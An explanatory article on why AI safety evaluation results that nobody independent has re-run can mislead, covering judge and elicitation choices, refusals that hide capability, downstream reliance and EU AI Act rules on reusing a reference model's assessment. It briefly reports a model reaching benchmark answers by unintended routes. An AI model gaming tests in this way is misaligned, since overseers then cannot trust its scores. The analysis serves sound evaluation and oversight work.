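# Reliance on AI safety evaluation results that nobody independent has re-run

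## What a safety result contains and what it means to rely on it

An AI safety evaluation tests an AI model, usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, for harmful behaviour, dangerous capabilities, or weaknesses in the safeguards around it. The company that trains the model (the upstream developer) runs many of these tests itself and publishes the findings at release in a document called a system card. Other companies then build products on the model, customers buy those products, and regulators decide whether the developer has met its duties. All of them usually read the findings without re-running the tests. A finding is an *unreplicated result* if nobody independent of its producer has repeated the test or checked the same claim with a new one.

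Whether it is sensible to act on a safety result that nobody independent has re-run depends a good deal on how it was produced. Suppose a developer reports that its Model M gave harmful answers to 10 of 1,000 test prompts. That is a *harmful-response rate* of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%.

The interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from which prompts happened to be drawn. If the developer had drawn a different thousand prompts from the same pool and changed nothing else, the rate would have shifted a little, and the interval indicates roughly how much. It doesn't account for mistakes in the pool, the settings or the scoring. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress this difference between sampling variation and systematic mismeasurement in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Most problems with safety results come from systematic mismeasurement.

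### The parts of the number

To get this result, the developer tested the March version of Model M on its own servers, with safeguards on. The developer's staff wrote the 1,000 prompts and asked each one once, in plain words, with no attempt to trick the model. A second language model, the *judge*, read every answer and marked it harmful or harmless. Partial answers hedged with warnings counted as harmless. Every prompt had the same weight in the average.

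A reader who sees only "1%" sees none of that, and each choice could have gone another way.

A safety result depends on which version of a model was tested. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports 1,535 harmful responses among 41,944 prompt-response pairs, or 3.7%, but the Gemma family of models averaged 5.55%, and the largest Gemma model did worst within that family. So a figure for the small Model M is a poor guide to the large one. Even the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on which company hosts it, for instance because a host may compress it to save money, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that test AI.

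The result also depends on the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier study and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten prompts filed under political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case and clearly not break it in two, with the other seven somewhere in between. A model that answers such questions helpfully gets a bad score for it. A set of requests so blatant that any model would refuse them distorts the score in the opposite direction, and Model M's 1% could come from a set like that.

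*Elicitation* is the effort a tester puts into drawing out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Model M's testers made plain requests and did not keep rephrasing them when the model refused. If they had, they would almost certainly have recorded more than ten harmful answers.

The failure rate can also depend on how many times each prompt is tried. Suppose the testers had asked each prompt ten times and counted it as a failure if any answer was harmful. If ten particular prompts always draw a harmful answer and the other 990 never do, the rate stays at 1%. If instead every prompt has a 1% chance of drawing one on each try, the rate rises to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. The original figure fits both cases equally well. In general, a prompt with chance *p* per try fails at least once in *K* independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Chouldechova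 and colleagues point out that at *p* = 1% and 392 tries, the number in one published attack study, this probability reaches 98%. They also measured the effect on an old model, Llama 2 7B Chat. An earlier team had reported harmful answers to 31% of its prompts with a single try each. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% with 50 tries per prompt, a high randomness setting and a slightly different judge.

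Changing the judge can change the result even when the answers stay the same. When Zhang (2026) reworded the judge's instructions in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, the rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, though the rate for GPT-4.1 varied by only 2.1 points.

The scoring rule can change the result substantially. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sorted answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, complied fully in 5.9% of cases and partly in another 10.9%, so its harmful-response rate is 5.9% or 16.8%, depending on whether partial answers count as harmful. The averaging method makes a smaller difference. Zhang's rates by category of harm average about 9.4% if every prompt has equal weight and about 7.1% if every category does, because copyright, the category with the most prompts,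 also had the highest rate.

Zhang adds that disagreement among judge instructions makes a benchmark under-specified rather than inaccurate. Model M's 1% seems under-specified too. The figure may be correct for the test the developer ran, but a reader who doesn't have the details cannot tell which test that was.

### Re-run, replication and audit

An outsider who doubts the 1% can do three different things about it, and people often use the words for them interchangeably.

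A *re-run* is the same test on the same model, carried out by someone else. Here, an outsider uses the developer's prompts, settings and judge to test the March version of Model M. The count will probably not be exactly ten again. Larsen tested four small models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of randomness setting and random seed. Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts. If a re-run of Model M's test finds 15 harmful answers, the difference may therefore be due to chance alone. If it finds 40, something is wrong: a miscount, a setting missing from the write-up, a different version of the model under the same name, or a made-up number. A re-run cannot expose a fault that both tests share. If the prompts were too mild, the outsider will also get about 1%, and the agreement will be falsely reassuring.

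The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a document that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its glossary defines reproducibility as the ability to get "consistent model evaluation results" from the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions, so that other researchers can validate, reproduce or improve on them. The glossary gives a successful reproduction by an independent third party as one example of how to show this. Another is securely releasing enough data, code and documentation to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, so a result can count as reproducible before anyone has reproduced it.

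A *replication* is a new test of the same claim with independently built materials. The outsider writes new prompts, chooses another judge, and tests whether Model M seldom gives harmful answers. Social scientists make a similar distinction. *REPRO-Bench* (2025), a set of tasks for checking published social science, follows the US National Academies in using "reproducibility" when the data and methods are the same, and "replicability" when the data are new but the methods are the same.

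Replication can expose mild prompts or a lenient judge, which a re-run can't, but disagreements are harder to interpret because several parts have changed at once. For example, in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a version of Llama-8B further trained on school mathematics problems had a harmfulness rate well below the original model's on one set of safety prompts, SORRY-Bench, but above it on another, BeaverTails-Intent. Two replicators, each using a different set, would have reported opposite findings about the same model without either making a mistake.

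An *audit* examines the organisation as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as a systematic process in which a qualified party reviews a company's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the company's statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. Suppose Model M's developer tried five prompt sets and published only the most favourable result. A re-run would confirm the 1%, and although a replication might produce a higher figure, nobody would know why. The other four results exist only in the company's files, so an auditor would need permission to read them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, and the higher levels aim to rule out deception as well as error. That depends on access to non-public information and on the company having kept the records. An auditor who checks the records but never queries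 the model may also miss a weak test that the company ran and recorded accurately.

### Two kinds of result, two opposite errors

Model M's 1% is the percentage of its answers that were bad. Other tests measure what a model can do, such as break into a computer network or plan a biology experiment. Suppose the developer also gave Model M 50 hacking exercises and it solved five, a score of 10%. People find a low score reassuring in both tests, but the two scores can be too low for opposite reasons.

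A tester can understate a harmful-response rate by missing harmful responses or by not using the prompts that would have produced them, and can understate a capability score by failing to bring out a skill the model has. The difference is clearest in refusals, which the developer hopes for in a harmful-response test but which leave the skill unmeasured in a capability test. If Model M refused 20 of the 50 hacking exercises and solved 5 of the other 30, its score is 17% with the refusals left out, but nobody knows whether it could have solved those 20. A version trained to help with everything could score anywhere from 10% to 50% on the same 50 exercises, assuming nothing else changes.

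A tester measuring how often the public will get harmful answers needs the model as released, safeguards included, while one measuring capability needs the safeguards removed, good tools and a generous computing budget. The EU Code accordingly asks developers to give evaluation teams the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower the estimates. Even then, a model's maximum capability is hard to establish. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger budgets and repeated chances to resubmit their work, but still treats its results as a conservative lower bound because more elaborate methods might get better performance from the same models.

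Either number can also be too high. Harmless prompts inflate a harmful-response rate, and looking up the answers online inflates a model's capability score. These errors cost the developer sales or delay a release, so the developer has strong reason to find them and much less reason to look for harmful responses or capabilities that its tests missed.

### Who acts on the number

The *tester* comes first, and may be an employee of the developer or an outside specialist. The tester decides when the test is good enough to stop and what to write down. All the details of the test still exist at this point. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep the full logs of the model's answers and the judge's verdicts. It also advises them to record the model version, hosting provider, exact code and every setting, because the logs may make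 no sense later without them.

The *upstream developer* decides whether to release Model M, with which restrictions, and what to publish. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, developers who find strong hacking or biology skills may make the model decline certain tasks for the general public, and those who find bad behaviour may disclose it or postpone the release. NPR also reports that system cards can give scant detail about how the developer reached its results. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a well-known benchmark. To evaluate it, a reader would need the prompts, the judging procedure, the version identifier and the scoring rubric, but they say the developer typically withholds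 the prompts and leaves out the instructions to raters. They argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible. This ranking comes from a position paper and is partly a matter of judgement, but it fits what NPR heard from evaluators.

The *downstream developer*, say a company making a homework helper, decides whether to build on Model M and whether to add its own filter. It might reason that if students send 20,000 bad requests a month, a 1% rate means about 200 harmful answers, or between 100 and 360 across the interval. This estimate is sensible as long as the students' requests resemble the test prompts and the homework helper runs Model M the way the testers did, but the company has probably checked neither condition.

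The *customer*, perhaps a school district, decides whether to buy, and may be told only that the product uses a model that passed its safety tests. The *regulator* decides whether the upstream developer has done what the law requires or whether to ask for more, and may have only the developer's account to rely on. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from NIST, the US government's standards institute, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports, and few people in those jobs could run the evaluation themselves.

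It would also make little sense for every company that builds on Model M to repeat the same test, because the thousandth would learn almost nothing that the first did not. Asking a thousand questions and having a judge score the answers is cheap, but an outsider needs the developer's prompts. The developer can have good reasons to keep them private, because later models may train on a public benchmark and score better than they should. Capability tests are even harder for an outsider to repeat because they take domain experts and time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio also had OpenAI's cooperation, which a homework company would not have.

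*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that relying on a shared assessment makes due diligence cheaper for businesses and government agencies, and lets firms without AI safety expertise adopt the technology too. That seems right, but the paper is describing an independent assessment. A company that relies on Model M's 1% figure avoids the same work, and so far nobody outside the developer has done it.

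## How downstream developers adopt results without re-running them

A company choosing a model rarely sees safety results as the testers recorded them. Anthropic released the language model Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 with a system card of more than 190 pages. In its executive summary, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports "high harmless response rates" (the percentage of responses that are not harmful) when a user makes a single harmful request, and safeguards that perform about as well as those of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. The summary gives no percentage, and the section with the results starts on page 52.

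The test conditions appear separately, in the card's introduction, where Anthropic says that it ran most of the evaluations itself and, unless otherwise stated, tested the final version of the model with safeguards on. It also found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, than through the API, which other companies' software uses to connect to the model. On the chat site, the model receives standing instructions before the conversation, called a system prompt, which include safety instructions. The API test had no system prompt. A company building a homework helper will use the API and write its own system prompt, so its product matches neither setup.

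### From the system card to the product's risk file

People who reuse a published result often drop its margin of error first. A table in Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives Claude Opus 4.1 a harmless response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29%), against 97.27% (± 0.43%) for Claude Opus 4. It also splits the newer model's rate by mode, with 98.45% in the default mode and 99.06% when the model reasons at length first. A sentence in the paragraph below the table repeats the two overall rates without the margins. Readers of the card can still find the margins in the table, but anyone who copies only that sentence into a slide loses both the margins and the split. They may also miss that the implied harmful-response rate fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%.

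Many companies then find the model in an online catalogue, such as Microsoft's Foundry, where they can compare and rent models. Microsoft states in its documentation that it has evaluated the models sold directly by Azure, its cloud business. All the others, including Anthropic's models and open models from the Hugging Face hub, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". It tells customers to run their own safety evaluations in either case. A buyer who doesn't read that documentation could easily assume that Microsoft had checked a Claude model because it appears in the catalogue.

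Foundry also has leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. Microsoft suggests that customers use them to compare and select models, but labels the feature a preview and doesn't recommend it for production work. Part of the safety ranking comes from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests in seven categories, from cybercrime to copyright violations. Microsoft sorts these into three groups and calculates an attack success rate for each "to proxy model safety". The rate is the share of attempts that drew out harmful content. A model that helps with chemical weapons but refuses to write harassment could get the same score as a model with the opposite weakness, although the difference would matter a great deal to a homework company or a chemical supplier choosing between them.

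Scores reported under the same test name can come from different tests. According to AIMS's *HarmBench*, an entry in a Stanford catalogue of AI tests, the original HarmBench evaluation applies 16 attack methods to its requests and scores the answers with a judge based on the model Llama 2 13B. HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, puts the same requests to models directly and uses a different judge. A model that refuses plain requests but complies when an attack method is used will look much safer on HELM Safety, and both scores may be labelled "HarmBench". Something similar happened to a collection of conversations in which people tried to talk Anthropic's early models into misbehaving. As AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* explains, the original data recorded attacks on 12 configurations of Anthropic's models, and HELM Safety now reuses the transcripts as 995 fixed test items. These items can't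 change tactics when a model refuses, as the human attackers could.

A copied number can also go out of date. In a revised system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered two scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 83.97% to 83.73% and from 86.81% to 86.57%. Using a better detection method, it had found more cases where the model reached the answer in an unintended way. For the first score, Anthropic marked three more answers wrong and did not run the test again. These are capability scores and the changes are tiny, but a safety result could need a much larger correction. Slides and spreadsheets based on the first edition would keep the old figure until someone updated them.

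By the time a school district sends the homework company a procurement questionnaire, the only question about testing may be whether the underlying model has passed safety tests. The company can truthfully tick "yes". It may also have to write its own risk file. Teichmann (2026) explains in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that the company bases its risk assessment on a model card or technical dossier from the upstream developer, then documents how its product uses and controls the model. He adds that this arrangement depends heavily on the quality and completeness of the upstream documents. The upstream developer's 1% figure now appears in a second document under a second company's name. A customer who reads both files might think that both companies had tested the model, when only the upstream developer had.

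### What EU law gives each reader

The EU's AI Act gives regulators and downstream developers different information about the same model. Under Article 53(1)(a), the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents. National authorities can request the documentation through the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The documentation includes the model's evaluation results, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Article 53(1)(b) covers what the provider must give to companies that build the model into their own systems, and Annex XII sets the minimum.

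The European Commission's *Annex XII* does not require providers to give downstream developers any evaluation results. The list covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, licence and instructions for integration. It mentions testing once, in an item about where the data used for "training, testing and validation" came from and how the provider curated it. A provider could therefore give the homework company everything on the list and leave out how often the model gave harmful answers.

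A downstream developer can request more information from signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* if it needs that information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet its own legal duties. Signatories promise to supply it within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, but may take trade secrets into account. A company making a product for children, for example, seems to need a harmful-response rate broken down by subject to understand the model's limitations, though it would probably have a harder time getting the test prompts.

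The Code also includes a standard form for model documentation, which marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream developers. Providers should give downstream developers their items without being asked, whereas the AI Office has to request its items and state its legal basis and purpose. The items for downstream developers include details such as the largest image the model accepts, but the form has no field for evaluation results. The closest item is a list of extra materials that the provider makes available, with "model evaluation code" as one example. A separate chapter of the Code covers additional documentation for the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". The form's duties do not apply to qualifying free and open-source models below that level, so a company that builds on one of them may have only what its makers chose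 to publish.

### How many buyers test for themselves

There seem to be no good figures on how many companies test a language model before they build on it. The closest evidence comes from American hospitals that use predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of getting worse or missing an appointment. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed survey answers from 2,425 hospitals for 2023 in the journal *Health Affairs*. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*. Of those, 61% evaluated the models for accuracy and 44% for bias. MedTech Dive reports that the hospitals used their own data for these checks.

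*Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating AI in healthcare, applies these percentages to "2,425 US hospitals using predictive models", but 2,425 is the number of hospitals that answered the survey question. Only 1,696 of them used such models.

Nong's figures may also understate how much checking hospitals did. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) separates hospitals that checked all or most of their models from those that checked only some or a few. In 2023, the first group made up 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias, so Nong's figures seem to count only those hospitals. Including hospitals that checked at least a few models raises the figures to 80% and 73%. In 2024, 71% checked all or most models for accuracy and 57% for bias. About half of the hospitals replied to the 2024 survey, usually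 through whoever knew most about their computer systems. Of the respondents using predictive models, 15% did not know whether anyone had checked them for accuracy.

Companies that use language models may not check results as often as hospitals do. A hospital eventually finds out which patients got worse, so it has a record against which to score the model. Hospitals also have experience of what happens when they don't check. The homework company has no past conversations labeled with the right verdict, so it would have to write prompts and choose a judge before it could check.

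### The Epic sepsis model

Epic sells electronic health record systems to hospitals, and it offered them a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Chang and colleagues report that in 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the supplier of their records system. These models come with software the hospital already has, along with the supplier's account of how well they work.

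Outside researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model got an AUROC of 0.63, which *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes as far below the performance Epic had advertised. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

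Suppose a hospital uses the model, with its AUROC of 0.63, to trigger a sepsis alarm. If the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow two bell curves of equal width, and the hospital sets the alarm to go off for 20% of the patients without sepsis, it will go off for only about 35% of the patients who have it. Staff will get many false alarms, and the model will still miss nearly two-thirds of sepsis cases.

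*Moving beyond the benchmarks* uses the case to illustrate what can happen when a developer evaluates a model on one population and hospitals use it on another. If that is what went wrong, Epic's original figure may have been accurate for the patients it was based on, and only a replication with different patients could have exposed the problem. The paper attributes most failures of predictive performance in healthcare AI to such differences between populations.

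The homework company, relying on a harmful-response score from someone else's prompts, is in much the same position as a hospital relying on Epic's brochure for its sepsis model. The parallel is loose, because a sepsis model predicts an event and a harmful-response test measures behaviour.

### Why so few companies re-run a test

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports several reasons Nong's team suggested for why hospitals skip local checks. Checks cost money, and hospitals have no financial incentive to run them and may not think anyone requires them. Some hospitals also lack the capacity, and some underestimate the harm a bad model can do. All of these reasons probably apply to companies that build on language models. Teichmann observes that downstream firms typically lack the expertise and computing infrastructure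 for extensive testing and treat the model as a given component.

Language models add their own obstacles to re-running a test. A company can't re-run a test whose prompts are private, and running one may violate the developer's usage policy. A harmful-response test consists largely of requests that the policy forbids, and a company that sends a thousand of them in an afternoon looks a lot like an abuser. Unless it gets permission first, it could lose its account and, with it, the product that relies on the model.

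Access is a further problem for capability tests. The safeguards on Claude Opus 5 block it from looking for security holes in compiled programs, so an outsider testing that skill through the ordinary API would mostly measure the effect of the safeguards. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version without safeguards to test whether the model could run a political influence campaign by itself, but customers get the version with safeguards.

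A company that wants to check can use a tool in Foundry to do some of the work. One AI model attacks the company's product and another scores the answers. The company doesn't have to write prompts, but the scoring model makes its own errors. When Microsoft compared the automatic scores with those of human labellers, they matched well on sexual content and self-harm but less well on violence and hate, so it advises customers to have people review the results. Because the tool tests the customer's finished product, a good score can't confirm the number in the system card.

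### When a re-run is worth its price

A company deciding whether to re-run a test can compare the cost with what it expects to save. Let *p* be the chance that the published result contains a material error, meaning one large enough to change the company's decision. Let *d* be the chance that a re-run would detect such an error, *L* the loss the company could then avoid, and *C* the cost of the re-run. The re-run is worth paying for if

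*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

*L* includes only losses that can still be avoided. If the homework company has signed a contract and will use Model M whatever the result of the re-run, *L* is close to zero and the money spent on the re-run is wasted. *L* is also smaller if the company already has a filter that catches most harmful answers. A re-run repeats any fault in the prompts, so if half of all material errors are in the prompts, *d* can't be much above 0.5, however careful the re-run is.

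Now take 200 companies that have all built products on Model M. Suppose that a re-run costs $20,000, that the published result has a 5% chance of a material error, that a re-run would catch the error 80% of the time, and that each company could then avoid a loss of $12,500. Each company expects to save

0.05 × 0.8 × $12,500 = $500.

If re-running a test costs $20,000 and would save each of 200 companies $500, no company has a financial reason to re-run it alone. But one re-run would save them $100,000 in total, so together they miss a net gain of $80,000 even though each has made a reasonable decision.

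Companies could share the bill for a re-run. Split 200 ways, it comes to $100 each, which leaves every company $400 better off. But a company benefits from a published re-run whether or not it paid. If only 60 companies share the bill, each pays about $333 and comes out $167 ahead, while the other 140 come out $500 ahead. If fewer than 40 share it, they lose money. The companies that paid could keep the result to themselves to punish those that didn't, but then 140 products would go on using a number that the paying companies might know is wrong.

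A single company with enough at stake would solve the problem for everyone. With these odds, it would need to face an avoidable loss of more than $500,000, since 0.05 × 0.8 × $500,000 = $20,000. Consistent with this, Chang and colleagues found that larger hospitals and those in a multi-hospital system were more likely to check their models. A check costs roughly the same however many patients the model will score, so it costs a larger hospital less per patient. The owner of a model catalogue is another good candidate, since it could test a model once for thousands of customers. Microsoft tests the models that Azure sells directly, but leaves the testing of Anthropic's models to customers.

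The simple rule leaves out false alarms, among other things. Suppose a re-run has a 5% chance of wrongly casting doubt on a sound published result. A false alarm then happens in 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of re-runs and a true one in 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%, so more than half of the alarms are false. If each false alarm costs a company $2,000 in delay, its expected saving falls from $500 to $405.

The rule also counts only losses that fall on the company. If a student gets a dangerous answer, much of the harm falls on the student and the family, and $12,500 may be a poor measure of it. All 200 companies rely on the same number, so if it is wrong, they all lose money at once, $2.5 million in total. A regulator or an insurer should worry about that more than any one company does. The 5% is also made up. Someone would have to re-run a fair number of published results to find the real figure, and knowing it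 is another benefit that no single company has a reason to pay for.

By contrast, the company can expect to save money by testing its own product. Suppose a test with realistic student requests costs $2,000, and there is a one-in-four chance that the homework helper behaves materially worse than Model M did in the developer's test. With the same chance of detection and the same avoidable loss, the expected saving is 0.25 × 0.8 × $12,500 = $2,500, which is $500 more than the test costs. No other company will run this test, and a perfect re-run of the developer's test wouldn't replace it.

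## How results enter regulatory decisions

A regulator can often require a developer to give details about a result, while a homework company that doubts a developer's 1% figure can only ask. In the EU, the regulator can also demand access to the model and run its own tests. So far, though, regulators have mostly just read the developer's account, as buyers do. The EU gets the fullest account, and its rules also allow a result for one model to be used in place of tests of another.

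### What the EU AI Office receives

The EU places its heaviest duties on models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, such as major cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, gives the current threshold as more than 10^25 calculations during training. Most large developers of such models follow the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, so it has to show another way that it complies with the law.

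A developer that has signed the Code must send the AI Office a *Model Report*, its risk assessment for the model, by the time the model goes on the market. The full report can be up to 15 business days late if the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and receives an interim version in the meantime. The report must contain every evaluation result relevant to the systemic risks and explain how the developer ran the tests, scored the answers and elicited the model's abilities. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The developer can redact the Office's copy only where national security law requires it.

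The developer also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Model M gave 10 harmful answers in 1,000, so five random samples from that test would have only about a 5% chance of including any of them. The Office can ask for more samples, and would have to do so to check a low failure rate.

The developer makes the main decision, whether to release the model, before the Office reads the report. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, usually as capability levels that a model must stay below, and apply a safety margin. After reading the report, the Office decides whether to accept the justification, ask questions or go further, but it does not approve the release.

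Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the Office is enforcing against definitions it has little power over. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and she argues that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. That seems a little too strong for signatories, who must justify their criteria and describe how they decided to proceed. But she is right that the developer largely chooses the standard the Office will judge it by.

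Signatories must update a Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined their case for release, such as evidence that the original assessment was inaccurate. For their most capable models, they also send an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

### When one model's result covers another

Appendix 2 of the Code lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one and skip some of the work of assessing it. This saves staff from repeating every test on a small, cheap model that is plainly weaker than one already assessed, so they can spend the time on more dangerous models. The provision applies to one risk at a time, so a model might qualify for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

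The developer first picks a *safe reference model*, which must meet three conditions:

1. Either the model went on the market before the publication of the Code's safety chapter in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment, the developer found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report.
2. The developer has sufficient visibility into the model's design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. Its own models meet this condition automatically. Another company's model can meet it too, if the developer has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training).
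3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

Under the route for older models, a model from early 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody ever assessed it under the Code and the AI Office has no report on it. Presumably the drafters thought that serious problems with these models would have come to light by now. The route mostly helps developers of small or specialised models, because a leading model from 2026 will score well above one from early 2025.

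The developer then compares the new model with the reference model. It must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm, or know of any difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. It also runs light-weight benchmarks, which are quick standard tests, and the new model's scores must all be lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard a minor gain in capability if it does not materially increase the risk.

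The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainties such as measurement error, but gives no number. Suppose the new model and the reference model each answer 200 questions and both get 40% right. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference then runs from the new model being about 10 points worse to about 10 points better. To be about 95% confident that the new model is no more capable, the developer would need it to score around 32% or less. These figures treat the two scores as independent. Asking both models the same questions would usually narrow the interval, but accepting equal scores on a test this short would still leave almost no margin.

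For a risk on which the new model qualifies, the developer does not have to engage outside evaluators before release or give them free access afterwards. It does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies on every risk it identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. It still sends the AI Office a Model Report, in which it must justify its choice of reference model and the comparison.

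METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes a section on similarly safe models in its template for company safety frameworks (METR, 2025), so it evidently expects developers to use the rule for such models. Outsiders will find it hard to tell how often developers use it, because developers don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies.

### How an error spreads from the reference model

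Model M solved 5 of 50 hacking exercises and refused another 20. Suppose its developer accepts the risk of cyberattacks if a model solves no more than 12. The developer counts the refusals as failures and finds Model M acceptable. It looked for a qualified outside evaluator but didn't find one. The Code allows it to proceed without one as long as it searched early and took the extra uncertainty into account. With the refusals trained out, Model M would have solved 15 exercises, so it is over the limit without anyone knowing.

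Model M becomes the reference for Model N, a cheaper version. On the 200-question benchmark, Model M scores 40% and Model N scores 31%, which is low enough to leave a proper margin. The comparison is accurate, because Model N is a little weaker than Model M. But with its refusals trained out, Model N would solve 13 of the 50 exercises, which puts it over the limit too.

The developer then releases Model N without an outside evaluation of its hacking skills, which would probably have been the best chance for someone to notice the refusals. The AI Office receives a Model Report for Model N that relies on the finding for Model M, and an official who checks the comparison will find nothing wrong with it. The homework company, choosing between the two models, may see no public summary for Model N and has no way to learn that the case for its safety depends on a test of Model M. If the developer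 also compares Models O and P with Model M, the same thing happens with each of them.

Eventually someone tests Model M without the refusals, and it loses its status as a safe reference model. The developer then has six months to find another reference for Models N, O and P, or to complete every part of the assessment that it skipped. This rule doesn't require the developer to take the three models off the market in the meantime. But if the developer finds a risk unacceptable during that time, other parts of the Code require it to act, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access.

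Sharing a reference also makes it more likely that every model is assessed wrongly at once. If four models each had a full assessment with an independent 5% chance of a material error, the chance of at least one error would be 18.5%, and the chance that all four were wrong would be about 1 in 160,000. If Model M's assessment covers all four models, and the comparisons add no errors of their own, both chances are 5%, because any error affects all four. The average number of models assessed wrongly is the same in both cases.

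If Model M's benchmark score is too high, perhaps because the questions leaked into its training data, a more capable model can score below it and qualify. If the score is too low, it is harder for new models to qualify, which costs the developer money but harms no one else.

For the new model, the reverse is true, and poor elicitation makes it look safer. Suppose Model N would get 45% with good tools and several attempts, but the developer gives it no tools and one attempt, and it gets 31%. It then qualifies for the exemption even though it is stronger than Model M. To guard against this, the Code requires the benchmarks to meet the same standard as the main evaluations, including state-of-the-art elicitation. But a developer that spends more on elicitation here risks losing its exemption. The AI Office should first check whether both models had the same tools, number of attempts and computing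 budget.

### One link or a long chain

If Model N can serve as the reference for a later Model Q, and Model Q for the one after that, a mistake about Model M could carry through a long series of models, of which only the first was fully assessed.

The Code's wording is open to interpretation. A reference model must normally have completed the full assessment. Signatories must carry out that assessment before they put any model on the market, with no general exception for similarly safe models. The exemption from outside evaluation is part of the rules for the assessment, so on one reading Model N did everything the process required and can become a reference.

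However, when a reference model loses its status, the last paragraph of Appendix 2 requires developers to complete all "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment for the models that relied on it. If parts of Model N's assessment remain to be done, Model N does not seem to have completed it.

The stricter reading seems better because it gives the word "completed" a meaning of its own, and because the Code's recitals call for interpretation in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. It would allow only one link, so the developer could compare Model Q with Model M, or with Model N after doing the parts it had skipped for Model N. But the Code doesn't expressly rule out a chain, and a developer could defend one in good faith. The AI Office could settle this with brief guidance. Models from before July 2025 don't raise the problem in the same form, since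 they qualify by date.

The answer matters because small tolerances add up. If the developer treats a rise of two percentage points as negligible, a chain of five comparisons starting from Model M's 40% could end with a model that scores 50%, even though every comparison passed. If each model has to be compared directly with Model M, none can pass with a score above 42%. Even then, any number of models can share Model M as their reference, so the strict reading would change nothing for Models N, O and P.

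### What the Commission can test, and what it has done

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Office can request technical documentation for general-purpose models, evaluate them, demand corrective steps and issue fines.

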